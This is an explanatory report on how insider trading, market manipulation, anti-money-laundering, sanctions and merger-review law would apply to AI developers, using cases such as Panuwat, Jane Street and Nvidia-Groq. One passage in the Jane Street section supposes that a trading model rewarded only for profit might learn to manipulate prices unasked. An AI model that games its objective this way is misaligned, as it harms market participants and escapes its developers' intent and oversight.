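No US statute defines insider trading. Courts derived the offence from a 1934 law against deception in securities trading, and the CFTC has a similar rule for swaps and commodities. The trader must have used material nonpublic information, meaning information that is not yet public and that a reasonable investor would consider important. For an uncertain event such as a merger, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter. The trader must also have deceived someone. Staying silent is deceptive only if the trader had a duty to speak, so every case must identify a duty and the person to whom the trader owed it.

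Under the classical theory, the duty is to the shareholders of the trader's own company. A director who buys the company's shares before good news is announced takes advantage of shareholders the director is supposed to serve. The theory does not cover traders who have no such duty to the shareholders. Vincent Chiarella worked for a company that printed takeover documents, worked out the names of the targets and bought their shares. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because he owed the sellers no duty.

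The misappropriation theory fills much of that gap because it bases liability on the trader's duty to whoever supplied the information. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that a person in this position deceives the source of the information by pretending to be loyal while secretly using the information. The Court added that someone who tells the source about the planned trade deceives nobody and so does not commit this offence, which in effect lets the owner of a secret waive the rule.

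*SEC v. Panuwat* extended the misappropriation theory to trading in the securities of a company that the secret was not about. In August 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. Seven minutes later, he bought securities of Incyte, another drug company (Mondaq's *The SEC Wins Shadow Insider Trading Trial*). Incyte had no part in the deal, but its shares rose when the deal became public. According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*, the trial court reasoned that news about one company was material to the other because both were in the same niche of the drug industry.

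The SEC sued in 2021, and a jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. That September, the judge ordered him to pay $321,000 (Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*), which was three times his profit and the most the law allows. The judge also held that the SEC did not have to show that Panuwat knew Medivation had prohibited the trades (Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*).

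An appeals court heard the case on 11 June 2026, and no decision is publicly known. Medivation's written policy banned using its secrets to trade the shares of "another publicly traded company", a phrase followed by a list that included suppliers and competitors. Panuwat says the list was complete and Incyte was not on it. One judge called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy", while another suggested that any evidence that the two companies competed might save the verdict. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) predicts that Panuwat will win a new trial at most. The judges also asked whether a written policy overrides an employee's general duty of confidence. If it does, an AI company could loosen the legal limits on its staff's trading by rewriting its policy.

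### Four trades on a secret model

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model that will change the value of several listed companies. The table gives four possible trades, with invented figures.

| Trade | Stake and profit | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee buys shares in a supplier before the announcement | $2 million of shares rise 25%, for a profit of $500,000 | Unlawful | Unlawful |
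| An employee bets on the release date | One million contracts at 20 cents each pay $1, for a profit of $800,000 | Uncertain, probably unlawful | Probably outside market abuse law |
| The developer sells short companies that the model will hurt | $1 billion of shares fall 30%, for a profit of $300 million | Generally allowed | Possibly unlawful |
| The developer runs the model on public data | $500 million earns 40%, for a profit of $200 million | Allowed unless manipulative | Allowed unless manipulative |

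The employee who buys the supplier's shares breaches a duty of confidence to the developer. It doesn't matter that the supplier is a separate company, because O'Hagan did not work for Pillsbury either. *Panuwat* would matter only if the employee bought shares in a similar company that had no order from the developer.

A court could make this employee give up the $500,000 and pay a penalty of up to three times as much. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC can recover illegal profits without proving that investors lost money (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court upholds broad reading of SEC authority to recoup ill-gotten gains*). The repayment and penalty together, F, can reach four times the gain G, in which case p × q × F > G holds if p × q is above one quarter. The possibility of up to 20 years in prison strengthens deterrence further.

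The employee who bets on the release date breaks the same duty. Prosecutors would face the arguments that Spagnuolo has raised, but they would have a better case here. An AI release can move share prices, so a contract on its date looks more like a swap than a contract on a search ranking does. The date is also commercially valuable to the developer, which would help prosecutors prove wire fraud even if the contract is not a swap.

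Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Neither theory of insider trading applies when the developer itself shorts companies it expects to hurt, relying on its own secret information. It owes no duty to those companies' shareholders, and it cannot deceive the source of the information because it is the source. A company planning a takeover may likewise buy some of the target's shares before it announces the bid. The developer would break the law if it used information that the companies it shorted had given it in confidence, perhaps as customers, or if it lied about its plans in order to move their share prices.

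Trading on advance knowledge of an AI release could yield large profits. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a hedge fund. Nobody has shown that the fund bet against Nvidia, but such a bet would probably have been legal under US insider trading law.

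A trade based on the model's analysis of public data is the safest of the four, because investors are allowed to draw better conclusions than others from the same facts. The developer would need a licence to manage other people's money but can generally invest its own without one.

The law applies differently if the four executives trade for themselves. The company's forecasts are its confidential information, even when the model produced them from public data. In the 1980s a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, R. Foster Winans, leaked the paper's forthcoming stock column to a broker, who traded on it. The column contained no corporate secrets, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Winans's mail and wire fraud convictions in 1987 because the column belonged to the newspaper. Executives who secretly traded on their company's forecasts might commit a similar fraud and breach their duties to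 the company. If an informed board agreed to the trading, there would be no deception and probably no insider trading.

The main weakness of the US approach to an AI lead is that the law protects a secret's owner from disloyal people, so it restrains the employee with $2 million much more than the developer with $1 billion.

### Europe's rule on possession

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, is meant to give investors more equal access to information. It bans trading on inside information by anyone who got it through their job, their shareholding or a crime, and by anyone else who knew or should have known that it was inside information. Prosecutors and regulators do not need to show that the trader deceived anyone or broke a duty, so permission from the information's owner is no defence.

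The developer's short sale is therefore riskier in Europe. Inside information must be precise, not yet public and likely to affect a price significantly, but it may relate to a company only indirectly. A developer that knows its model will do most of what a listed accounting program does, and knows the release date, may well have inside information about the program's maker. A general expectation that AI will hurt software companies is probably too vague. The regulation lets traders act on knowledge of their own plans to buy or sell shares, but a product launch is a different kind of plan.

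The regulation restricts the other trades less. It does not treat research based on public data as inside information in itself, which protects a developer that runs its model on such data. It also covers only financial instruments linked to a European trading venue, so it probably does not cover a bet on Polymarket.

### Jane Street and the limits on a better forecast

A trader with an excellent model can also make money by moving prices. Market manipulation law forbids some ways of doing this, even when the trader uses only public information. A recent example is India's action against Jane Street, a US trading firm.

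Jane Street traded options on Bank Nifty, an index based on the prices of about a dozen Indian bank shares. India's market regulator, SEBI, found that on 17 January 2024 the turnover in Bank Nifty options was about 350 times that in the shares. Someone who moved the share prices slightly could therefore make a much larger profit on the options.

According to SEBI, Jane Street did this in two stages that day. In the morning it bought about $525 million of bank shares and related futures, which pushed the index up. While the index was high, it built an options position worth about $3.9 billion that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. Jane Street lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $88 million on the options.

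SEBI alleged manipulation on 21 days between January 2023 and March 2025. Over the whole period, Jane Street earned about $4.3 billion from trading in India. On 3 July 2025, SEBI barred the firm from the market and ordered it to hand over $567 million in alleged illegal gains. Jane Street deposited the money within two weeks, and SEBI let it trade again later that month, on condition that it avoid such trading. Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in September.

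Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing ordinary arbitrage, buying shares that were cheap compared with the options and selling the options, which brings the two prices back together. This is plausible for some of the trading, since heavy demand from small investors can distort option prices. SEBI's strongest evidence is that the options position was more than seven times the size of the morning's purchases. A trader who only wanted to profit from the price gap would normally keep the two sides closer in size.

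A developer that ran its model on public data could face the same dispute. If the developer rewarded the model only for profit, the model might learn to move prices even though nobody asked it to. US manipulation law generally requires intent, so the developer could argue that it never meant to move them. American courts also disagree about whether genuine trades can be illegal because of their purpose alone. The EU's regulation is stricter because it also bans trades likely to give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, even if the trader did not intend those effects.

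Intent becomes easier to prove after a warning. India's National Stock Exchange cautioned Jane Street in February 2025, and SEBI later cited the firm's similar trading in May as a reason for its emergency order. The order also took the disputed money before any final ruling. In the deterrence formula, this protects q, the chance of successful enforcement, because the trader cannot spend the gains on resisting the regulator.

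### How large gains become visible

SEBI began its inquiry because of a trade secret lawsuit. In April 2024, Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, Millennium, over a valuable strategy they had allegedly taken. Lawyers revealed in a New York court that the strategy involved Indian options, and the press reported it. By then the trading that SEBI later challenged had been going on for more than a year.

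After a major announcement, surveillance staff at exchanges routinely search for accounts that made well-timed purchases just before it. US investigators can then send the company a list of the traders' names and ask whether its staff recognise any of them. This works well against the employee who bought the supplier's shares, but it is a poor way to detect a model that makes thousands of modest profits on public data, because no single announcement explains them.

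Reporting rules reveal large positions even when nothing looks suspicious. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it publicly, within five business days if the investor may seek to influence the company. Firms that manage at least $100 million in listed US shares must publish their holdings every quarter, up to 45 days after the quarter ends. The developer with $500 million invested would probably have to file these quarterly reports, but they would not show shares bought and sold within the same quarter. The four executives would not have to file them for their private accounts.

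The developer's $1 billion short sale would be harder for the US public to see, because those quarterly reports leave out short positions. The SEC adopted a rule in 2023 requiring large investors to report their short positions to it, but has repeatedly postponed the deadline. The EU requires investors to tell regulators when a net short position reaches 0.1% of a company's shares, and publishes positions of 0.5% or more.

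Reports of this kind give regulators a reason to ask questions, but they do not stop a trade. They name the account holder, which may be a company whose real owner is not listed on the form.

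## The US company ownership register: money laundering and sanctions law

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Most US states do not ask who that is when someone forms a company. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make companies report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau. In 2025, the Treasury exempted nearly all of those companies. Investigators now depend mainly on bank records to identify the beneficial owner of an American company.

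### What the register was for

Under the Act, a beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. If the four executives formed a company to hold their trading profits and owned it in equal shares, each would own exactly 25%. FinCEN's original rule would have required the company to report all four, with their dates of birth, addresses and identity document numbers, even if nobody suspected a crime. Companies formed in 2024 had 90 days to file, and later ones had 30.

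The AI developer that employs the executives would probably not have had to file. The Act exempts 23 kinds of organisation, including large operating companies, mostly because other authorities already regulate them or collect similar information. Its main targets were shell companies, which exist only on paper. The register was never public. Police, intelligence agencies and some regulators could ask to search it, and banks could do so with the consent of the company they were checking.

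Federal agencies made little use of the register. The six law enforcement agencies that had access ran about 3,700 searches between June 2024 and March 2026, according to *Illicit Finance* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Monthly searches peaked at 836 in September 2024 and fell to a low of eight in March 2025. FinCEN blamed the decline on lawsuits and rule changes. These figures are poor evidence of what a complete register could have done, because most companies had until January 2025 to file and many never did.

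### From 32.6 million companies to 28,000

FinCEN's 2022 rule covered 32,556,929 companies. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the main deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the Corporate Transparency Act. The Supreme Court let enforcement resume in January 2025, but on 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or companies. FinCEN exempted them in an interim rule on 26 March, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026.

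Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they may leave out their American owners. FinCEN estimates that there are about 28,000 such companies, fewer than one in a thousand of the original total (Aschettino, *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*). About 13,000 had filed by the end of 2025.

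The Act allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies if it finds that their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to law enforcement, and if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing. Both officials agreed. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the reports a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners".

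In May, GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) found that shell companies formed in the United States can pose significant risks, and that state filings often name officers or managers who may not be the real owners. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to fill the gap, but the Treasury disagreed.

Business groups had meanwhile challenged the Act as unconstitutional, but they lost in a federal appeals court on 16 December 2025. The court held that Congress could require the reports under its power over commerce, and that the requirement was not an unreasonable search (Holland & Knight, 2025). The government then told the Supreme Court that its new rule might make the case moot (MLex, *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*). On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear that case and a second one.

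Three weeks later, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued from the other side. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN rewrote the Act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and that it did not properly consult the two officials whose agreement it needed. The Act sets no limit on the size of an exempt class, and the government has both officials' signatures, although it seems unlikely that Congress created a national register and also meant to let the Treasury empty it. No ruling was publicly known in early December.

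The states also want to stop FinCEN from deleting the records that Americans had already filed. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) gives February 2027 as the deadline for the deletion and warns that the records might include evidence of unsolved crimes. A later administration could restore the reporting duty with a new rule, but it would have to collect the deleted information again.

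### One payment of $50 million

Suppose the four executives' company has made $50 million by trading on the unreleased model's forecasts. It now invests the money in a private fund that is buying a German robot manufacturer.

| Institution | What it can see | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's US broker | The trades, the profits and the owners' names | Identify the owners and report suspicious activity |
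| The company's US bank | $50 million arriving from the broker and leaving for the fund | The same, and pass on the payer's details with the payment |
| The fund's investment adviser | The investor, and what the fund will buy | No federal duty to report suspicious activity until 2028 |
| The seller's bank in Germany | A large payment from an American fund | Identify its own customer and report suspicions to the German authorities |

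US banks and brokers have had to identify the owners of their company customers since 2018, under a rule FinCEN issued in 2016. FinCEN relaxed that rule in February 2026. Banks now need to ask about owners only when a company first opens an account, when facts cast doubt on its earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). On 17 November FinCEN proposed to make the change permanent. WilmerHale welcomes the proposal in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) because asking the same customer the same questions for every new account achieves little.

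That is reasonable in itself, but the Treasury had defended the exemption partly by arguing that investigators can get owners' names from banks. The American Bankers Association replied that banks cannot carry the burden alone (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Bank records are also spread across thousands of institutions, so an investigator must first find out which one a company uses.

A bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects that the money comes from crime. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer. The bank has 30 days to file after it detects the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and it may not tell the customer about the report. Filing does not stop the payment, and the $50 million could easily be in Germany weeks before FinCEN receives the report.

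If the company paid in cryptocurrency, the exchange that handled the payment would have to register with FinCEN, identify its customer and report suspicious activity. In 2025 Congress extended such duties to companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar. Regulators proposed the detailed rules in 2026 (NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*).

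The investment adviser probably knows the most about why the executives want the robot manufacturer. In 2024 FinCEN adopted a rule requiring many advisers to run anti-money-laundering programmes and file suspicious activity reports from January 2026, but it later postponed the start to January 2028.

### Lawful profits

Money laundering usually means handling the proceeds of another crime. When the bank asks where the $50 million came from, the executives can say it came from trading and show the broker's statements. The bank might still file a report, since few new companies move that much money. But if the executives' board had approved the trading and the model had used only public data, investigators would probably find no crime behind the money.

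If the executives had instead defrauded their employer by trading secretly, hiding the profits could be a second crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The money laundering charge against Michele Spagnuolo, the Google engineer who bet on search rankings, also depends on an earlier crime, because his winnings were criminal proceeds only if his bets were fraud.

Under US law, sending money abroad to promote certain crimes, such as bribing a foreign official, is money laundering even if the sender earned the money honestly. Apart from this exception, money laundering law does not apply to a lawful fortune, however quickly it grew or whatever its owners plan to do with it. A complete ownership register would not have changed this, because investigators would still have needed a reason to look up who owned the company.

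### How much the system catches

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The group wanted lighter rules, and its figure leaves out reports that investigators find in FinCEN's database years later. Even so, one report about lawful trading profits would be unlikely to attract attention.

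Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. If confiscation were the only penalty, criminals would keep almost 99 cents of every euro. Estimates of criminal profits are rough, and the 1.1% figure doesn't measure how many people the rules deter.

Banks can also fail to monitor transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department found that the bank had not automatically monitored 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, over six years. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts in that time.

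These results make the cost objection harder to dismiss. FinCEN estimated that the full register would cost $21.7 billion in the first year (about $670 per company) and $3.3 billion a year after that (about $100 per company). That is not much for one business, but nearly all the businesses paying it would have been honest. Of the 118 comment letters FinCEN received on the exemption, 40 supported it, 28 opposed it and 50 were neutral.

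### Europe's registers

In 2018 the EU required member states to open their company ownership registers to the public. Its highest court struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022, in a case brought by a Luxembourg company and a business owner. The court held that letting anyone look up an owner's identity and holdings seriously interfered with privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary. Several countries closed their registers to the public within days.

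The EU's 2024 directive gives access to company ownership registers to people with a "legitimate interest" in preventing money laundering, and presumes that journalists and campaign groups working on the subject have one. Governments had until 10 July 2026 to write this into national law. A regulation that applies from July 2027 will standardise the definition of an owner and make some foreign companies register too, for example when they buy property in the EU.

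The European ruling limited who may read the registers, while the American exemption removed companies from the register. If the executives came to own more than a quarter of the German manufacturer through the fund, the manufacturer would have to name them in Germany's register, but their own company would not have to name them in the US register. In June 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked the US to make accurate ownership information available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026).

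### Sanctions

Sanctions can freeze money that was lawfully earned. Under a 1977 emergency powers law, the president declares an emergency and issues an order describing who may be listed. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then names people and companies, without needing a court's permission or giving warning. Once a name is on OFAC's main list, Americans must freeze that person's property, report what they froze within ten business days, and stop doing business with that person. Someone who deals with a listed person by mistake can still owe a civil penalty of twice the transaction's value.

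A listing also covers companies that the list does not name. Under OFAC's 50% rule, a company is blocked if listed people together own half of it or more, for example if one owns 30% and another owns 20%. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both are blocked, even though the person's share of B is only a quarter. A bank can apply this rule only if it knows who owns its customer, so the loss of the register weakens sanctions as well.

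A sanctioned company can lose its cloud services within days. On 18 July 2025 the EU listed Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and documents, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service by the end of the month. An AI developer that rents all its computers could lose access to its own models just as quickly.

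The four executives face less risk from OFAC, because the emergency law covers property in which a foreigner has an interest and the government rarely uses it against Americans. Their foreign partners are easier targets, as the sanctions on the investors in Linwei Ding's start-up showed. The president and the Treasury can also lift sanctions or grant exceptions by license, so a company with political connections may get relief that others do not.

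A listed person can sue or ask OFAC to reconsider. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, and the government may show them classified evidence that the listed person never sees. A successful challenge can take years. In August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that made payments hard to trace and that North Korean hackers had used. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC could not block the service's self-running code because nobody owned or controlled the code, so it was not property. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025, 31 months after adding it.

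The reasoning in that case would not protect a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company owns the model and can switch it off. Model weights that anyone can download are more like Tornado Cash's code, and a court might find that OFAC has no power to block them.

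## Nvidia's deal with Groq: merger review

In the United States, a company making a large acquisition usually has to go through merger review, which requires it to notify the government and observe a waiting period, during which officials can ask a court to stop the purchase. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took on the technology and most of the staff of a competitor, Groq, without buying the company itself. (Groq is not connected to xAI's chatbot Grok.) The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia was trying to avoid review.

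### A licence and most of the staff

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. On 24 December, Groq announced that Nvidia would receive a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so Groq could still license it to others. Jonathan Ross, who founded Groq, would join Nvidia along with Groq's president and other employees. Groq would keep its cloud service and continue under a new chief executive. About 90% of the staff were moving, according to Axios figures quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal sure looks like an acquisition*.

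Press reports put the deal's price at about $20 billion. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of $17 billion, of which Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed the rest within a year. Nvidia bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the technology's future development.

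Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it has acquired a business. Nvidia nevertheless told reporters that it "did not acquire Groq", according to Catenaa. The accounting treatment and the statement can both be correct, because merger law and accounting rules define an acquisition differently. But the accounts make it hard to describe the deal as mainly a technology licence.

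### How officials review an ordinary purchase

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before certain purchases of shares or assets. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* sets the thresholds for 2026. Companies must generally report any purchase above $535.5 million. They must generally report a purchase between $133.9 million and $535.5 million only if one company has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The lowest threshold was $126.4 million when Nvidia made its deal, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

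The buyer and the seller each file a form describing the deal and their revenues by industry, along with documents in which their executives or directors analysed the deal's effect on competition. A longer form, introduced in February 2025, also asked them to explain where they compete and what they supply to each other. A federal judge in Texas struck that form down a year later, and companies may use the old one while the FTC appeals (dates from Davis Polk, 2026).

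The companies must then wait, typically for 30 days. If officials are still worried, they issue a "second request" for many more documents, and the companies must wait another 30 days after supplying them. Officials can end the wait early. They have to sue to block the deal. In September 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, defended a new policy of bringing these cases only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

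Regulators challenge few mergers in court. Companies reported 260 deals in November 2026 (Robinson 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). That month the FTC and 13 states announced a suit to block the $3.5 billion purchase of a veterinary products supplier. States can also sue without the federal agencies, so a friendly federal administration cannot fully protect a merger.

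Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a purchase whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" in some market. Officials often start by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the results, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. A merger between companies with shares of a% and b% raises the score by 2ab. In their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presumed a merger illegal if it left the combined company with more than 30% of a market and raised the score by more than 100.

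Nvidia has roughly 90% of the market for high-end data centre GPUs, the chips most developers use for AI, according to the US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026). If Groq had 1% of that market, buying it would raise the market's concentration score by 2 × 90 × 1 = 180. Nvidia could argue that inference chips form a separate market, which even the senators call more competitive. But in an ordinary purchase, it would have to make that argument before taking over Groq's staff.

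### The timetable Nvidia avoided

The table compares Nvidia's deal with an ordinary $17 billion purchase announced on the same day. It assumes that the companies file within about two weeks, receive a second request and take five months to answer it.

| Date | Ordinary purchase | Nvidia and Groq |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | The companies announce the deal | The companies announce the deal |
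| 9 January 2026 | They file, and the first wait begins | No filing is publicly known |
| 25 January | They are still waiting | Nvidia has paid $13 billion |
| 9 February | Officials issue a second request | Nvidia has the licence |
| 16 March | The companies are collecting documents | Nvidia announces a processor using Groq's technology |
| 9 July | They finish supplying documents, and the second wait begins | The Justice Department is investigating |
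| 10 August | The wait ends, and officials sue or let the deal close | The Justice Department is investigating |

Without a second request, an ordinary purchase could have closed on 10 February. The Justice Department has introduced a narrower, faster kind of second request, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. But Nvidia had reason to expect a long review. It had agreed to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion in September 2020, the FTC sued to block the purchase 15 months later, and Nvidia abandoned it in February 2022.

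The Justice Department opened its investigation soon after Nvidia and Groq announced their deal and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The public learned of this only in September 2026, from a *New York Times* story summarised in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). According to that story, the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal.

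A fine for failing to file would hardly hurt Nvidia. The maximum in 2025 was about $53,000 a day, or $19 million for a year's delay. That is about 0.1% of the price of the deal and less than an hour and a half of Nvidia's profit, which was $120 billion in its last financial year. Even if Nvidia were certain to be caught and fined, the penalty F would be far smaller than any plausible gain G from avoiding a review that might have stopped the deal.

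### Why a licence may escape notification

The HSR Act covers purchases of shares, purchases of assets, and purchases of controlling interests in businesses that are not corporations. Companies usually treat non-exclusive licences and hiring as outside the Act, because the owner keeps the licensed technology and hiring staff is not a purchase. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* notes that such a licence does not transfer control. It also reports that Nvidia used a similar structure with the AI company Poolside, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 of its staff.

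Federal rules tell officials to disregard any arrangement companies use to avoid filing and to judge the substance of the deal. Warren and Blumenthal rely on this rule and say Groq was acquired "in all but name". They argue that a licence to Groq's technology is worth less to other customers now that the engineers who would improve it work for Nvidia. Talks between Groq and OpenAI, which wanted faster inference chips, reportedly ended after the deal.

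The government would still have to show that Nvidia chose this structure to avoid filing. Nvidia could say that it wanted the engineers quickly and had no use for Groq's cloud business. That is plausible, but it does not explain why so few of Groq's staff stayed behind to compete.

Officials can challenge a deal under section 7 even if the companies did not have to report it, as WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) notes. Finding a remedy is difficult because a court cannot order several hundred engineers to return to their old employer, although it can order a company to sell a factory. The court could perhaps make Nvidia share some technology with competitors, but that would not rebuild Groq's team.

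### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft had made a similar deal in March 2024. It hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the other staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, which the companies described as a licensing fee, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided it could review the hiring as a merger. UK law covers the acquisition of an "enterprise", meaning the activities of a business or part of one, and the CMA found that Inflection's team and know-how qualified. In September 2024 it cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but found Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review.

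In June 2024, the press reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection to avoid merger notification. No US action against the deal is publicly known. Meta's deal with Scale AI and Google's with Windsurf followed in the summer of 2025 (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026).

The British approach is better suited to companies whose main asset is their staff. But it is a weaker advance check, because companies generally do not have to notify the CMA of a merger and can often complete it before the CMA looks at it.

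In March 2026, the two US agencies asked in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) whether companies should have to report deals that combine hiring with licences, including some non-exclusive ones. They wrote that such deals can leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". Davis Polk warns that the rule would be hard to draft, because companies sign ordinary software licences and hire from competitors every day. One way to limit the burden would be to require notice only when a large payment comes with the departure of much of the workforce. No such rule was publicly known in early December.

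For now, officials have to find these deals themselves. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting them before they closed. He also said companies no longer needed "clever ways to get around the antitrust laws", since the FTC would not delay a lawful merger.

### Buying companies in other industries

Closing the licensing gap would not stop a rich AI company from buying firms that do not compete with it. Suppose the four executives' company has earned $100 billion and buys a tractor manufacturer, a freight railway and a chain of newspapers. It would have to report each large purchase and wait before completing it. But its share of each market was zero before the purchase, so 2ab is zero, and officials would normally have no grounds to object based on market shares. Smaller purchases might not need reporting at all. Some industries have their own checks,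 such as required approval for taking over a bank or a telecoms licence.

Nvidia already has money on this scale. It spent more than $70 billion in cash in its last financial year on investments, including stakes in customers and partners, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026).

Officials can sometimes stop a company from buying a firm in a different market from its own. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld an order that Procter & Gamble give up the bleach maker Clorox, partly because smaller bleach companies would fear Procter & Gamble's advertising budget. Officials might similarly object to an AI developer buying a newspaper or a railway if it could then favour its own newspapers or cut off a rival railway's software. They would still have to show harm to competition in a particular market, and the final ruling on Clorox came ten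 years after the purchase.

The government has also tried to use section 7 against corporate size in general. In 1969 it sued the conglomerate ITT, which was buying companies in unrelated fields such as insurance and fire sprinklers. It argued that a wave of such mergers would concentrate the whole economy. The judge in the sprinkler case ruled that only Congress could add such a test to the law. In April 1971 President Richard Nixon ordered officials to drop their appeal, then relented, and the government settled with ITT that summer.

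### Foreign buyers

The United States also reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, separately from competition. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can review a purchase that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, for example if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets.

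Most investors can choose whether to notify CFIUS, but some purchases involving critical technology or foreign governments require notice at least 30 days before closing. A full review usually takes up to 90 days, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. If nobody notifies CFIUS, it can act years later. For example, the Chinese company Kunlun bought a majority stake in the dating app Grindr in 2016, and in 2019 CFIUS made Kunlun agree to sell its stake.

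Whether CFIUS can act depends on who the buyer is, regardless of how it made its money. A foreign AI developer buying an American robot manufacturer could face review, and so could an American fund if a foreign investor received enough control over the manufacturer. The four executives could buy the same company without CFIUS review if they were American citizens using their own money. If they bought the German robot manufacturer mentioned earlier, Germany might review them as foreign investors, as China reviewed Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus.

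### Should the test be wider?

Supporters of a wider test argue that economic power becomes political power even when no company has a monopoly in any market. An owner of railways, newspapers and factories can influence coverage, pay for campaigns and threaten to close plants in many places at once. Officials would also need to act before the owner became too rich to restrain. The US Congress did not pass a 1979 Senate bill to ban mergers between companies that each had more than $2 billion in sales or assets, or a 2022 Senate bill to ban most purchases above $5 billion.

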